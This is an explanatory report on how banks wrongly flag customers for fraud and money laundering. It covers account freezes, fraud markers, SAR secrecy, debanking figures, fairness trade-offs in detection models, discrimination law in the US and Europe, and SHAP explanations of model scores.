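| Declines a card payment | Usually minutes | Confirm the payment and try again |
| Delays a transfer | Up to four business days | Answer the bank's questions |
| Freezes the account | Days to months | Show where the money came from, or complain |
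| Refuses an application | No fixed period | Complain, or apply elsewhere |
| Closes the account | Permanently | Complain, or open an account elsewhere |
| Records a fraud marker | Up to six years | Ask the bank to delete it, then complain |

A declined card payment is the easiest mistake to correct because the bank can ask the cardholder, often by text message, whether they made the payment. It can also check a transfer with the customer. An honest customer's transfer eventually goes through, but a four-day delay can make them miss a deadline for buying a house.

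An account freeze can last for months. A British bank that suspects it is holding criminal money could commit a crime by paying it out, so it asks the National Crime Agency for consent. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the bank has to wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that period by up to 186 days. Meanwhile, the customer may be unable to pay rent or wages.

Someone refused by one bank can immediately try another, but some people run out of banks to try. The UK therefore gives people who don't qualify for an ordinary account a right to a basic one. Even so, some firms declined as many as 35.7% of applications for basic accounts in a year, for any reason including suspected crime, according to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority's debanking report*. (The Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, regulates British financial firms.)

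### Fraud markers that other banks can see

Many British banks share information about suspected fraud through Cifas, which runs a national fraud database. If a bank believes somebody lied on an application, it can record a marker against that person's name. Other members find the marker when they check the person's next application, so one bank's mistake can lead several others to refuse the same customer.

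A bank needs more evidence to record a marker than to file a SAR. It must have reasonable grounds to believe that somebody committed or attempted a fraud or other financial crime, and its evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous", according to *DRN-5946650*, a published decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

To have a marker removed, a customer may need to go through four steps:

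1. Complain to the bank that recorded the marker and get its final response.
2. Ask Cifas for a copy of the data it holds. Cifas' *Complaints Form* makes clear that it will not review a complaint without this request.
3. Ask Cifas to review the marker.
4. If the bank and Cifas both refuse to remove it, complain to the ombudsman, as the law firm Gherson suggests in *Challenging a CIFAS marker* (2024).

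The customer first has to discover that the marker exists. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6003168*, a man complained in August 2025 about a marker that Think Money, a provider of current accounts, had recorded in 2022 for a false application. Think Money admitted its mistake, arranged to delete the marker and offered him £100, which it later raised to £150. It is unclear whether a member of staff or a computer program made the mistake.

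The Santander case in *DRN-5946650* looks more like the result of a rule. The bank recorded a marker against a man because his name and several other details on his loan application matched those on earlier fraudulent applications to other firms. Software usually makes such comparisons, though a person may have reviewed the match. This kind of matching can flag victims of identity fraud, because if a fraudster has used somebody's real details, the victim's own honest application will match them too.

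Even a customer who gets a marker removed may struggle to show what harm it did. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6168203*, a Barclays customer blamed a marker for the loss of a mortgage and for trouble with accounts at other banks. The ombudsman was not persuaded that the marker alone had caused him to lose the mortgage, or that it had caused the other problems, and found Barclays' offer of £200 reasonable. Customers in this position need evidence about other banks' decisions, which those banks may not have explained.

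In the United States, ChexSystems keeps reports of misused bank accounts for up to five years. Consumers can dispute an entry, and the company generally has to investigate within 30 days. Banks can also share suspicions directly with each other. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), a law firm's review, describes guidance FinCEN issued in June that allows institutions to share a suspicion of fraud without identifying any criminal proceeds. The law shields them from liability for doing so. Sharing may stop a fraudster from moving to another bank, but it can also spread a mistaken suspicion about a customer.

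### Why a bank may not mention a report

Customers often notice no effect from a suspicious activity report (SAR), because a bank can file one and leave the account open. US regulations forbid a bank to disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal whether one exists. In the UK, telling a customer about a report is a crime called tipping off if it is likely to harm an investigation, punishable by up to two years in prison.

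These reports are secret mainly because a launderer who learned of one could move the money, destroy evidence or warn others. Secrecy also protects the bank employees who write the reports, and it keeps others from learning that a bank suspected an innocent person.

But secrecy can also keep innocent people from correcting mistakes. Suppose a woman sells her late father's vintage cars and makes three cash deposits of $9,000. The bank's software flags them as possible structuring. The investigator is allowed to ask her where the money came from, because the secrecy covers the report and not the deposits, and a few receipts could settle the matter. But if the investigator files a SAR based on the records alone, she won't know there is anything to explain. The report will go into FinCEN's database, where it could come up in a search years later.

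If a bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a customer and then closes her account, its staff cannot tell her about the report, and those she speaks to may not know about it. She cannot obtain it by suing, and American law protects banks from liability for filing SARs. A British customer has somewhat better prospects because the ombudsman can examine the bank's evidence in confidence. But the ombudsman may not be able to show it to her, in which case she has to guess what to rebut.

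Banks can also sometimes use these rules as an excuse for silence, because a customer cannot tell whether the law requires it. City AM's *More than 140,000 small business accounts were 'debanked' last year* (2024) reports that banks often cite financial crime concerns to explain why they can tell a customer little or nothing about a closure.

### How many customers are affected?

British banks ended 453,230 customer relationships mainly for financial crime reasons in 2024/25, ten times as many as in 2016/17, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). The count includes both guilty and innocent customers. It also covers crimes such as benefit fraud, and someone who lost accounts at two banks would count twice.

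James Graham of the Prosperity Institute, a think tank, argues that "nobody believes another 453,000 people are financial criminals". UK Finance, the banks' trade body, replies that banks close accounts only after extensive review, according to GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*. Neither side has measured how often the banks are wrong. If 95% of the 453,000 closures were correct, more than 22,000 would still be mistakes.

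Complaints give only a rough idea of the error rate. The UK financial ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about account closures in 2023/24, up 44% in a year, according to figures published by the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2024). The ombudsman ruled for the customer in 36% of cases, compared with 27% or less in each of the previous three years. The increase in complaints may partly reflect news coverage, as the ombudsman's chief executive acknowledged in a letter quoted in *'Debanking' complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge*.

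*Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco* (Kubiak, 2024) reports that only 705 of those complaints involved suspected financial crime or politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions, and their families and associates). That is about one complaint for every 580 relationships that banks ended for financial crime reasons that year. Guilty customers have little reason to complain, but some innocent ones probably give up or don't know they can complain. The 36% is also a poor guide to the share of closures that were wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to complain and the ombudsman can uphold complaints about too little notice.

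Figures for all account closures are larger but are a poorer measure of wrongful flags. Eight banks closed just under 142,000 small business accounts in 2023, or about 2.7% of the total. Lloyds and NatWest gave fraud and financial crime as the reason for most of their closures. HSBC said about two-thirds of its roughly 26,000 closures concerned dormant accounts or customers' "financial viability", according to The Independent's *More than 140,000 businesses debanked by major lenders over past year*.

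There seems to be no official count of genuine card payments that banks decline by mistake. Banks cannot easily count them, since a shopper who pays with another card may never report the problem. The number is probably large, because even a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean a million wrongful declines for every billion genuine payments.

### When monitoring costs more than the customer earns

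A bank may also drop a customer it does not suspect of any crime. Suppose a shop that takes a lot of cash earns its bank $400 a year, and its deposits raise 30 alerts a year. If each alert costs $20 to dismiss, the bank spends $600 on alerts and loses $200 on the account, even if every alert is false. The bank could also be penalized if it misses a real crime, which makes the account even less attractive.

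A false alert can also make later ones more likely. If a model treats past alerts as a sign of risk, as the one at DNB could, a customer whom investigators have repeatedly cleared may still get higher risk scores.

It is hard to say how often banks close accounts for this reason. The FCA's *UK payment accounts access closures update* found that banks most often cited inactivity and concerns about financial crime. Banks also told the Treasury Committee that some businesses fell outside their "risk appetite", the amount of risk they are willing to accept. A bank could cite financial crime concerns or risk appetite whether it suspects a customer or merely finds them expensive to monitor.

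### The US campaign against debanking

The term "debanking" covers closures of this kind, and also closures over politics or reputation. In the best-known British case, which concerned reputation, the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's account in 2023, partly because of his views. People made that decision, and Farage obtained internal papers showing their reasons. A customer suspected of laundering would find it much harder to get such papers, because the bank can withhold anything that might harm an investigation.

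The American government has focused on banks that restrict services for political or reputational reasons. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to find and penalise banks that had restricted services because of customers' political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities. In December the OCC (2025) published preliminary findings on the nine largest national banks it supervises. Between 2020 and 2023, these banks restricted services to industries such as coal, firearms and private prisons, often to protect their own reputations. Some also had policies that could trigger extra checks on customers with bad press. The banks often attributed their restrictions on digital assets to concerns about financial crime instead.

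By June 2026, federal prosecutors had reportedly subpoenaed several large banks for the names of people they had dropped and the reasons. The OCC's full report, released in October, found that all nine banks had policies that may have led them to deny or limit services on these grounds, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, went further and called the report "irrefutable evidence" that the banks had discriminated. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then announced its own crackdown, which could test the limits of its authority, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*.

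The law firm Winston & Strawn points out in *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation* that the OCC's preliminary report ignored regulators' role in debanking. Many of the banks' restrictions appear consistent with the standards that examiners previously applied to reputation risk.

This campaign may do little for customers whom a model has wrongly flagged. Gould says that banks need not serve everyone but should judge each customer on "objective, risk-based criteria". A bank could argue that a score from its monitoring system is such a criterion. Other government policies may be pushing banks to close accounts. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reports that more than 20,000 American consumers abruptly lost accounts in the months before June 2026, and that experts linked this to the administration's immigration policies.

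### Britain's notice rules and their exceptions

In the UK, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) require a bank closing an account to give at least 90 days' notice, explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and say how to complain. These rules cover contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. Customers with older contracts are entitled only to two months' notice, and the regulations don't require the bank to give them reasons.

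The exceptions remove much of this protection from wrongly flagged customers. A bank need not give any notice if it cannot complete its legally required checks on the customer, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has used the account, or will use it, in connection with a serious crime. An innocent customer's payments can easily provide such grounds. Where the notice rules conflict with another legal duty, such as the ban on tipping off, the other duty takes priority.

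Even a customer who gets the full 90 days may lose the account before the ombudsman reaches a decision. More than half of the cases of all kinds that the service resolved in 2025/26 took longer than three months, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

Financial firms wanted to be able to act quickly. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025), an earlier draft would have required a bank to reasonably believe that a serious crime was involved. Firms objected that this standard would be too hard to meet, and the Treasury lowered it to suspicion. Their concern is reasonable, since 90 days' warning would give a real launderer plenty of time to move the money.

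EagleBank, an American bank, left suspicious accounts open and agreed in June 2026 to pay about $9.7 million. Its compliance staff had tried to close the accounts, which belonged to favoured clients who were exploiting the delay in processing cheques, but senior executives repeatedly overruled them. Rules against debanking could make it harder for compliance staff to win such arguments if managers fear being accused of discrimination, although such rules would not have caused the failure at EagleBank.

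Under FinCEN's April 2026 proposal, regulators could generally penalise a bank for how it runs an established anti-money laundering programme only if the failures were "significant or systemic". Banks would then have less to fear from missing a single case, and so less reason to drop innocent customers who trigger many alerts. The change would also weaken their incentive to investigate customers who are guilty.

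## Do the models flag some groups of people unfairly?

A model can flag innocent members of one group more often than those of another, even if it is equally good at finding criminals in both. When the groups' crime rates differ, no adjustment to an imperfect model can remove every disparity at once, so someone has to decide which disparity matters most. Researchers have found disparities by gender and country, but mostly in simulated payments, which are a poor guide to the size of the problem at real banks.

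### Three kinds of equality that conflict

A bank could aim for any of these:

- **Equal false positive rates.** An innocent customer is equally likely to be flagged in either group.
- **Equal recall.** The model catches the same share of criminals in each group.
- **Equal precision.** A flag is equally likely to be right in each group.

Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers in each of two groups. In group A, 0.2% of customers launder money, and in group B, 0.1% do. The model has 80% recall and 4% precision in both groups.

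| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers | 200 | 100 |
| Launderers caught | 160 | 80 |
| Innocent customers | 99,800 | 99,900 |
| Innocent customers flagged | 3,840 | 1,920 |
| False positive rate | 3.85% | 1.92% |

At 4% precision, the model wrongly flags 24 people for every launderer it catches. It catches twice as many launderers in group A, so it also flags twice as many innocent people there.

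Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, use a formula from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that makes the conflict general. With p for the group's base rate:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

If recall and precision are the same in both groups, only the base rate can differ, and the false positive rate has to differ with it. The bank can equalise any two of the three measures, but the third will then be unequal:

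| What the bank equalises | False positive rate (A, B) | Recall (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and precision | 3.85%, 1.92% | 80%, 80% | 4%, 4% |
| False positive rate and recall | 3%, 3% | 80%, 80% | 5.1%, 2.6% |
| False positive rate and precision | 1.92%, 1.92% | 40%, 80% | 4%, 4% |

The bank could produce the last row by randomly discarding half of group A's flags, which shows that equality can be wasteful. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

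A bank could instead flag the same share of each group. *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (M Y, Ravindran and colleagues, 2022), a study of online payments at the software company Adobe, rejects this approach for fraud detection. Fraud rates in the study's data differ greatly between countries, so equal flag rates would mean either accepting many fraudsters or declining many honest customers.

The best measure of fairness depends on the crime. In card fraud, low recall for a group harms its own members, because criminals are using their cards. In laundering, low recall for a group mainly helps its launderers, so innocent members have more reason to care about the false positive rate. Pombal and colleagues also chose the false positive rate for account opening, where a wrongful flag denies an honest person a bank account.

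### When the measured base rates are wrong

The difference in base rates may come from which customers the bank chose to investigate. Suppose groups A and B each have 100,000 customers, of whom 200 are launderers. If investigators examine group A closely and find all 200, but find only 100 in group B, the bank's records will show base rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, although the true rates are equal.

A model trained on these records will tend to give group A higher scores than group B. It will flag more innocent people in group A because of where investigators looked, and miss more launderers in group B. The extra flags will also produce more confirmed cases in group A, which will seem to justify the higher scores. The bank cannot detect this bias by comparing the groups' error rates, because it calculates those rates from the same records.

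### Proxies

A model that isn't given a customer's ethnicity or religion can still use it indirectly through proxies. These are features that partly reveal which group somebody belongs to, such as a postcode, a first language or regular payments to relatives in a particular country. Several weak proxies together can identify a group quite accurately, even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

Some proxies are also evidence of laundering. Criminals send money abroad, but so do migrants supporting their families. A bank would lose information about laundering if it removed every feature connected with migration, but it will probably flag more innocent migrants if it keeps them.

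### When official guidance names the risk factors

Regulators encourage banks to look for laundering using facts closely related to nationality, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with card fraud. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) lists a customer's country, residency and account age among the indicators that regulators recommend. It gives the example of international students, who have new accounts, foreign backgrounds and payments from abroad. An honest student can therefore match several official risk factors at once.

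American guidance has recently moved further in this direction. In May 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury to warn banks about people working without authorisation and their employers (White House, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*, 2026). FinCEN (2026) and three banking regulators issued the warning in June, saying that a customer's use of an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) may be a risk factor. The tax authority issues ITINs to people who cannot get a Social Security number, including some who live in the country lawfully.

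One warning sign is a customer who works in an industry such as farming or construction, opens an account with an ITIN, and uses the account for little except sending money abroad. This also describes many people who are just supporting their families. FinCEN and the regulators say that no single warning sign is decisive and that banks should look at all the circumstances. Unlike an investigator, a model can consider only the circumstances that the bank has recorded.

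The guidance could also affect future training data. FinCEN asks banks to mark related suspicious activity reports with a special phrase. If banks examine ITIN holders more closely, they will file more reports about them, and a model trained on those reports may learn to treat an ITIN as suspicious in itself.

On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed changes to its customer due diligence rule, which requires banks to identify the people who own or control their business customers. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's summary, two of the changes bear on immigration:

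- The rule would confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it.
- Banks could no longer accept an ITIN in place of a Social Security number when identifying an owner.

The proposal covers only the owners of business customers, not people opening personal accounts, and it doesn't require banks to ask everybody about immigration status. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The FDIC (2026), which insures American bank deposits, welcomed the proposal, saying it would give banks more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats. WilmerHale advises banks to proceed carefully because Congress, state authorities or a later administration may question why they collected the information and whether they passed it to immigration enforcement. A bank that records immigration status could also use it as a feature in a monitoring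 model.

### Planting bias in real account applications

Pombal and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai added different kinds of bias to real data to find out what makes a model unfair. They used more than 500,000 online applications to open accounts at a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They assigned each applicant to an artificial group, A or B, and controlled how the groups differed.

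For each kind of bias, the researchers made ten versions of the data. They trained six types of model on the first six months of applications and tested them on the last two, with the threshold set to flag 5% of all honest applicants. They counted a model as fair if one group's error rate was between 0.8 and 1.25 times the other's, a standard borrowed from American employment regulators.

| How group A differs from group B | Honest applicants in A | Fraudsters in A |
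|---|---|---|
| It has two or four times as much fraud | Flagged more often | Missed less often |
| Its fraud is harder to recognise, but equally common | Flagged more often | Missed more often |

When group A had more fraud, the model wrongly flagged more of its honest applicants but also caught more of its fraudsters, as the formula predicts. When group A's fraud was harder to recognise, the model wrongly flagged more of its honest applicants and missed more of its fraudsters.

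In the first case, removing the group label from the model was enough to balance the error rates, but this probably worked only because the labels were artificial. The researchers assigned groups according to whether an application was fraudulent, so nothing else about an honest applicant revealed the group. Real groups differ in where they live, what they earn and how they use their accounts, so a model can still use these details as proxies for the group after the label is removed.

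In the second case, removing the group label widened the gap in false positive rates. Pombal and colleagues had added two features that helped identify fraud in group B but not in group A. Without the label, a model could not learn to treat these features differently for each group.

The researchers also tested the effect of wrong labels. They marked some of group A's honest applicants as fraudsters in the training data until the group appeared to have twice as much fraud as group B. The models then wrongly flagged group A more often in the test data, where the labels were correct. In a reverse experiment, group A actually had twice as much fraud, and the researchers hid some of it until the groups looked equal. This tended to balance the error rates.

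Group size alone made no difference to fairness on average. But when one group was very small, chance differences between versions of the data could make a model unfair to either group. A bank that tests its model only once may therefore get a misleading result for a small minority. It also can't rely on one type of model to be fair, because random forests were the fairest in most of the experiments but the least fair when fraud was harder to recognise in one group.

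Feedzai has also published the Bank Account Fraud datasets, which let other researchers run experiments of this kind. Jesus and colleagues generated six artificial datasets from a bank's real records, each with a million applications to open an account. One imitates the original data, and the other five contain differences between age groups that the researchers added, such as different fraud rates. The datasets are useful for comparing remedies, but the size of a disparity in the five altered versions depends on the researchers' choices.

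### Gender and card fraud

Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) describe *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* as the first published bias audit of models for payment fraud. They trained LightGBM on two simulated sets of card payments and compared its errors for men and women. Most of them work at Featurespace, which sells fraud-detection software.

Their main point concerns measurement. If 0.2% of one group's honest payments and 0.1% of the other's are flagged, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, although one group gets twice as many wrongful flags. They therefore divide the difference by the larger rate:

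relative gap = difference between the two rates ÷ larger of the two rates

In this example, the gap is 50%. Kamalaruban and colleagues treated any gap above 5% as significant.

At a threshold that gave five wrongful flags for every fraud caught, recall was similar for men and women, but the relative gaps in precision and false positive rate were significant in both datasets. When the researchers set a separate, stricter threshold for each gender, recall differed too. Leaving gender out of the model did not help, probably because other features acted as proxies for gender.

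Different fraud rates among men and women may explain part of the disparity. In one dataset, the rates differed by about 10%, enough to produce a similar gap in false positive rates even if recall and precision were equal for both groups. In the other dataset, they differed by only 2.4%, so this explanation is less convincing there. The measures also ignore the direction of the gap, so they do not show whether men or women were wrongly flagged more often.

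Groups that are flagged at equal rates can still suffer different amounts of harm. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that a declined payment for essential goods matters more than one for a luxury. They also recommend looking at each cardholder's experience over many payments, since a group's average may look acceptable even if a few of its members are declined repeatedly.

### Is it the country or the behaviour?

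Multerer and colleagues, from the Swiss research institute IDSIA and the bank UBS, asked why a model for detecting money laundering flags payments from one country more often than payments from another. The model might respond to the country itself or to behaviour that is more common there. They regard a difference caused by behaviour as potentially acceptable, but not one caused by the country itself.

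Their method compares what the model would do in imaginary situations. With the United States as the reference country:

direct effect = flag rate (other country, US behaviour) − flag rate (US, US behaviour)

indirect effect = flag rate (other country, that country's behaviour) − flag rate (other country, US behaviour)

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

Suppose the model flags 10 in 10,000 payments labelled as American. It flags 14 if only the label changes to another country, and 15 if the behaviour changes as well. The direct effect of the label is 4 in 10,000, and the indirect effect through behaviour is 1 in 10,000. Relative to the original 10, these are 40% and 10%.

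The researchers used a small AMLworld dataset of about 5 million simulated payments. The dataset doesn't include countries, so they assigned artificial ones based on bank names or currencies. They measured behaviour by combining the number and total value of each account's payments. They stress repeatedly that, because the data is simulated and the countries are artificial, readers can't draw conclusions from the results about laundering in any real country.

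The models tested were XGBoost and two graph neural networks, GIN, described earlier, and PNA, in which each node combines its neighbours' messages in several ways at once. The effects in the table are relative to the model's flag rate for the United States and cover 21 other countries.

| Model | F1 without country and behaviour | F1 with both | Direct effect, lowest to highest | Median indirect effect |
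|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.19 | −53% to +43% | +51% |
| GIN | 0.20 | 0.42 | −79% to +590% | −14% |
| PNA | 0.56 | 0.58 | −14% to +46% | −15% |

GIN gained most from the extra information and also responded most strongly to the country label. Changing only the country label to one particular country made GIN almost seven times as likely to flag a payment. In the simulated data, 0.45% of payments with that label were laundering, compared with about 0.1% overall. This difference was an accident of the simulation, but GIN had probably learned to use the label as a sign of laundering.

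Multerer and colleagues see the results as an example of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, because they tested only three models and the most accurate, PNA, had fairly small effects. They also added country and behaviour together, so it is unclear how much of GIN's improvement came from the country label.

The method also depends on someone deciding which behaviour is a legitimate reason for a flag. Even if migrant status has no direct effect on a model's flags, the model could discriminate indirectly through behaviour. For example, if it flags people for sending small sums abroad, innocent migrants still receive most of the wrongful flags.

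### Evidence from real customers

The Adobe study by M Y and colleagues used real online payments. Its fraud model excluded all protected attributes (characteristics covered by discrimination law), but the false positive rate and the share of missed fraud still varied by country. This is good evidence that disparities occur outside simulations, but the study covers purchases, not laundering, and a payment's country is only a rough guide to the payer's nationality or ethnicity.

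Much of the concern about laundering checks comes from what customers report. Muslims in the Netherlands and the United States, for example, have complained that banks question them about ordinary payments and charitable donations. These complaints matter because customers know about questions and delays that are not included in a bank's error rates. But a customer can rarely tell whether a model, a hand-written rule or a member of staff prompted the questions or delays, or whether the bank asked other people with similar payments the same questions.

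A bank could check for unfair flagging by comparing how often it flags innocent customers in each group. But banks often have no record of a customer's religion or ethnicity. Kamalaruban and colleagues mention estimating ethnicity from surnames and addresses, though these estimates are sometimes wrong, and customers may reasonably object to their bank making them. Selective labels would also distort the comparison.

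### Remedies and what they cost

**Removing protected attributes** from the model is the simplest remedy, but the model can still use proxies for them. In the studies above, it worked only when the researchers had created groups with no proxies. If the bank also deletes the information from its records, disparities can be harder to find, so a bank may want to keep protected attributes for testing.

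**Separate thresholds** for each group can equalise one kind of error directly. In the first example, the bank could raise group A's threshold until its false positive rate fell from 3.85% to 1.92%. If recall in that group then fell from 80% to 65%, the bank would flag about 1,900 fewer innocent customers but miss 30 more launderers, or about 64 fewer wrongful flags for each extra launderer missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is. The bank could instead equalise the rates by lowering group B's threshold, but it would then flag more innocent people in group B.

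M Y and colleagues set a separate threshold for each country at Adobe:

1. Try a range of thresholds for each country and record the errors at each.
2. Discard thresholds at which a country's false positive rate is more than two standard deviations above the average.
3. From those that remain, choose the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall for each country.
4. Repeat until every country is within the permitted range.

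They report that this considerably reduced the disparities in both kinds of error, but their standard permits large differences. If five countries had false positive rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, all would pass, even though honest customers in the last country would be nine times as likely to be flagged as those in the first.

Setting separate thresholds by race or religion is also generally illegal under discrimination law, even when the aim is to reduce a disparity, because the bank would be treating customers with the same score differently based on their group.

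**Constrained training** builds fairness into the model. In a simple version, the training program minimises:

prediction errors + λ × difference in false positive rates between groups

The bank chooses λ. When λ is zero, the disparity has no effect on training, and a higher λ allows more prediction errors in order to reduce the disparity. FairGBM, a program from Feedzai, adapts the idea to boosted trees and adjusts the weight on fairness automatically during training. Training requires each customer's group, but the finished model can score new customers without it. This approach avoids separate thresholds for each group, but it usually lowers recall, and it equalises only the errors that can be identified from the bank's labels.

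All three remedies leave the model with the same information or less. If fraud is harder to recognise in one group, the bank may do better to look for features that separate that group's honest customers from its fraudsters. Only this approach can reduce wrongful flags and missed cases at the same time. Investigating more unflagged customers from groups that the old rules neglected would also improve the labels.

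### Discrimination law in the United States

The law distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected characteristic and applying the same rule to everyone with unequal results. Americans call these disparate treatment and disparate impact, and Europeans call them direct and indirect discrimination. A model that uses ethnicity as a feature raises the first issue. If its developers unintentionally include proxies for ethnicity, that raises the second.

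The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law on lending, covers characteristics such as race, religion, sex and national origin. Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to the consumer group NCLC. Under this test, a practice with a disproportionate effect on a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

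In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing the effects test and declared that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

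The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The courts may still disagree with the bureau. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes the outcome as unclear, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a law. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending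 Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such lawsuit.

For now, a bank whose fraud model refuses credit to one ethnic group more often than others is unlikely to face action from these federal agencies unless they find evidence that the bank meant to discriminate. Using a proxy chosen to exclude a group would still be illegal. Lenders may consider immigration status when it affects their ability to recover a debt, but may not use it to disguise discrimination by national origin.

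The Act also covers only credit. It may protect someone whom a model wrongly refuses a credit card, but it generally doesn't protect a customer whose current account triggers a money-laundering alert.

### Discrimination law in Europe

European law still prohibits indirect discrimination in banking services as well as credit. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A later directive applies a similar test to indirect sex discrimination.

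The EU's Racial Equality Directive does not cover different treatment based on nationality, and no equivalent EU directive covers religious discrimination in services, so protection for Muslim customers depends largely on national law. A separate EU directive forbids banks from discriminating by nationality or residence against people living legally in the EU who want a payment account. Britain's Equality Act covers religion, nationality and ethnic origin, and permits a practice with unequal effects only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

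Preventing money laundering is a legitimate aim, so a dispute would probably be about whether the bank needed that particular model or threshold. A bank would find it hard to defend a model if another one caught nearly as many launderers and wrongly flagged far fewer people in the affected group. If the bank has never compared its model with alternatives, it may have little evidence that the disparity was necessary.

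## Can a flag be explained, and do explanations help?

A bank can calculate how much each feature contributed to a model's score, even if the model combines hundreds of decision trees. These calculations help developers check a model, but there is little evidence that they help the people who review its flags. In the most realistic experiment with professional fraud analysts, explanations made the analysts slower and did not improve their decisions.

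### Who needs an explanation

An investigator needs to know where to look in an account and whether the alert might have an innocent cause. Banks interviewed for *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) considered investigators the most important audience for explanations of models that detect money laundering.

A validator, who tests a model before the bank uses it, needs to know whether the model relies on something it shouldn't. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) gives an example from PaySim, a set of simulated mobile payments. A model reached a nearly perfect average precision of 0.998, but only because of a quirk in the simulator. In 99% of the frauds, the sender's balance changed by exactly the amount of the payment, compared with 21% of honest payments. Without the sender's balances, average precision fell to 0.768.

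A regulator's examiner needs evidence that the bank understands and controls its model, while a customer needs to know what to correct. However, a bank often cannot tell this to a customer it suspects of laundering.

Who needs the explanation also depends on what the software is allowed to decide. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, based on 23 interviews at a European bank, found that whoever is liable needs the explanation, and that liability changes when a model closes alerts itself instead of only ranking them for investigators.

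### Dividing a score among the features

The most common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the features are the team and the score is the winnings. The share of feature i is:

share(i) = sum over all sets S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ score(S and i) − score(S) ]

S is any set of features other than i, |S| is its size, and n is the total number of features. Score(S) is the model's average score when it has only the features in S, with values from other customers filling in the rest. The formula amounts to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the score rises when feature i is added.

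Suppose a model uses two facts: the account is new, and money leaves it within a day. The score is 0.01 with neither, 0.05 with only the first, 0.03 with only the second, and 0.20 with both.

| Order | Rise from new account | Rise from fast withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| New account first | 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Fast withdrawals first | 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17 | 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02 |
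| Average (the share) | 0.105 | 0.085 |

The shares add up to 0.19, which is exactly the difference between 0.20 and 0.01.

Real models have far more features. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a LightGBM model with 280 features that the Singaporean bank OCBC uses to find money mules. No computer could go through every subset of the 280 features, but a program called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the model's decision trees to calculate exact shares quickly.

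### What the shares leave out

The shares don't show how much of the score comes from facts in combination. In the example, the two facts raise the score by 0.04 and 0.02 on their own but by 0.19 together, so 0.13 comes from the combination. SHAP splits that 0.13 equally between them, which gives the new account a share of 0.105. If the account were older, the score would be 0.17 lower, though an investigator who sees that share might expect it to be only 0.105 lower.

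The shares also describe how the model calculated a score, not what caused a crime. At OCBC, the most important feature was the customer's age, and older customers tended to get higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment as mules. The shares cannot show this, because the same result could arise if police and investigators had examined more of the older mules.

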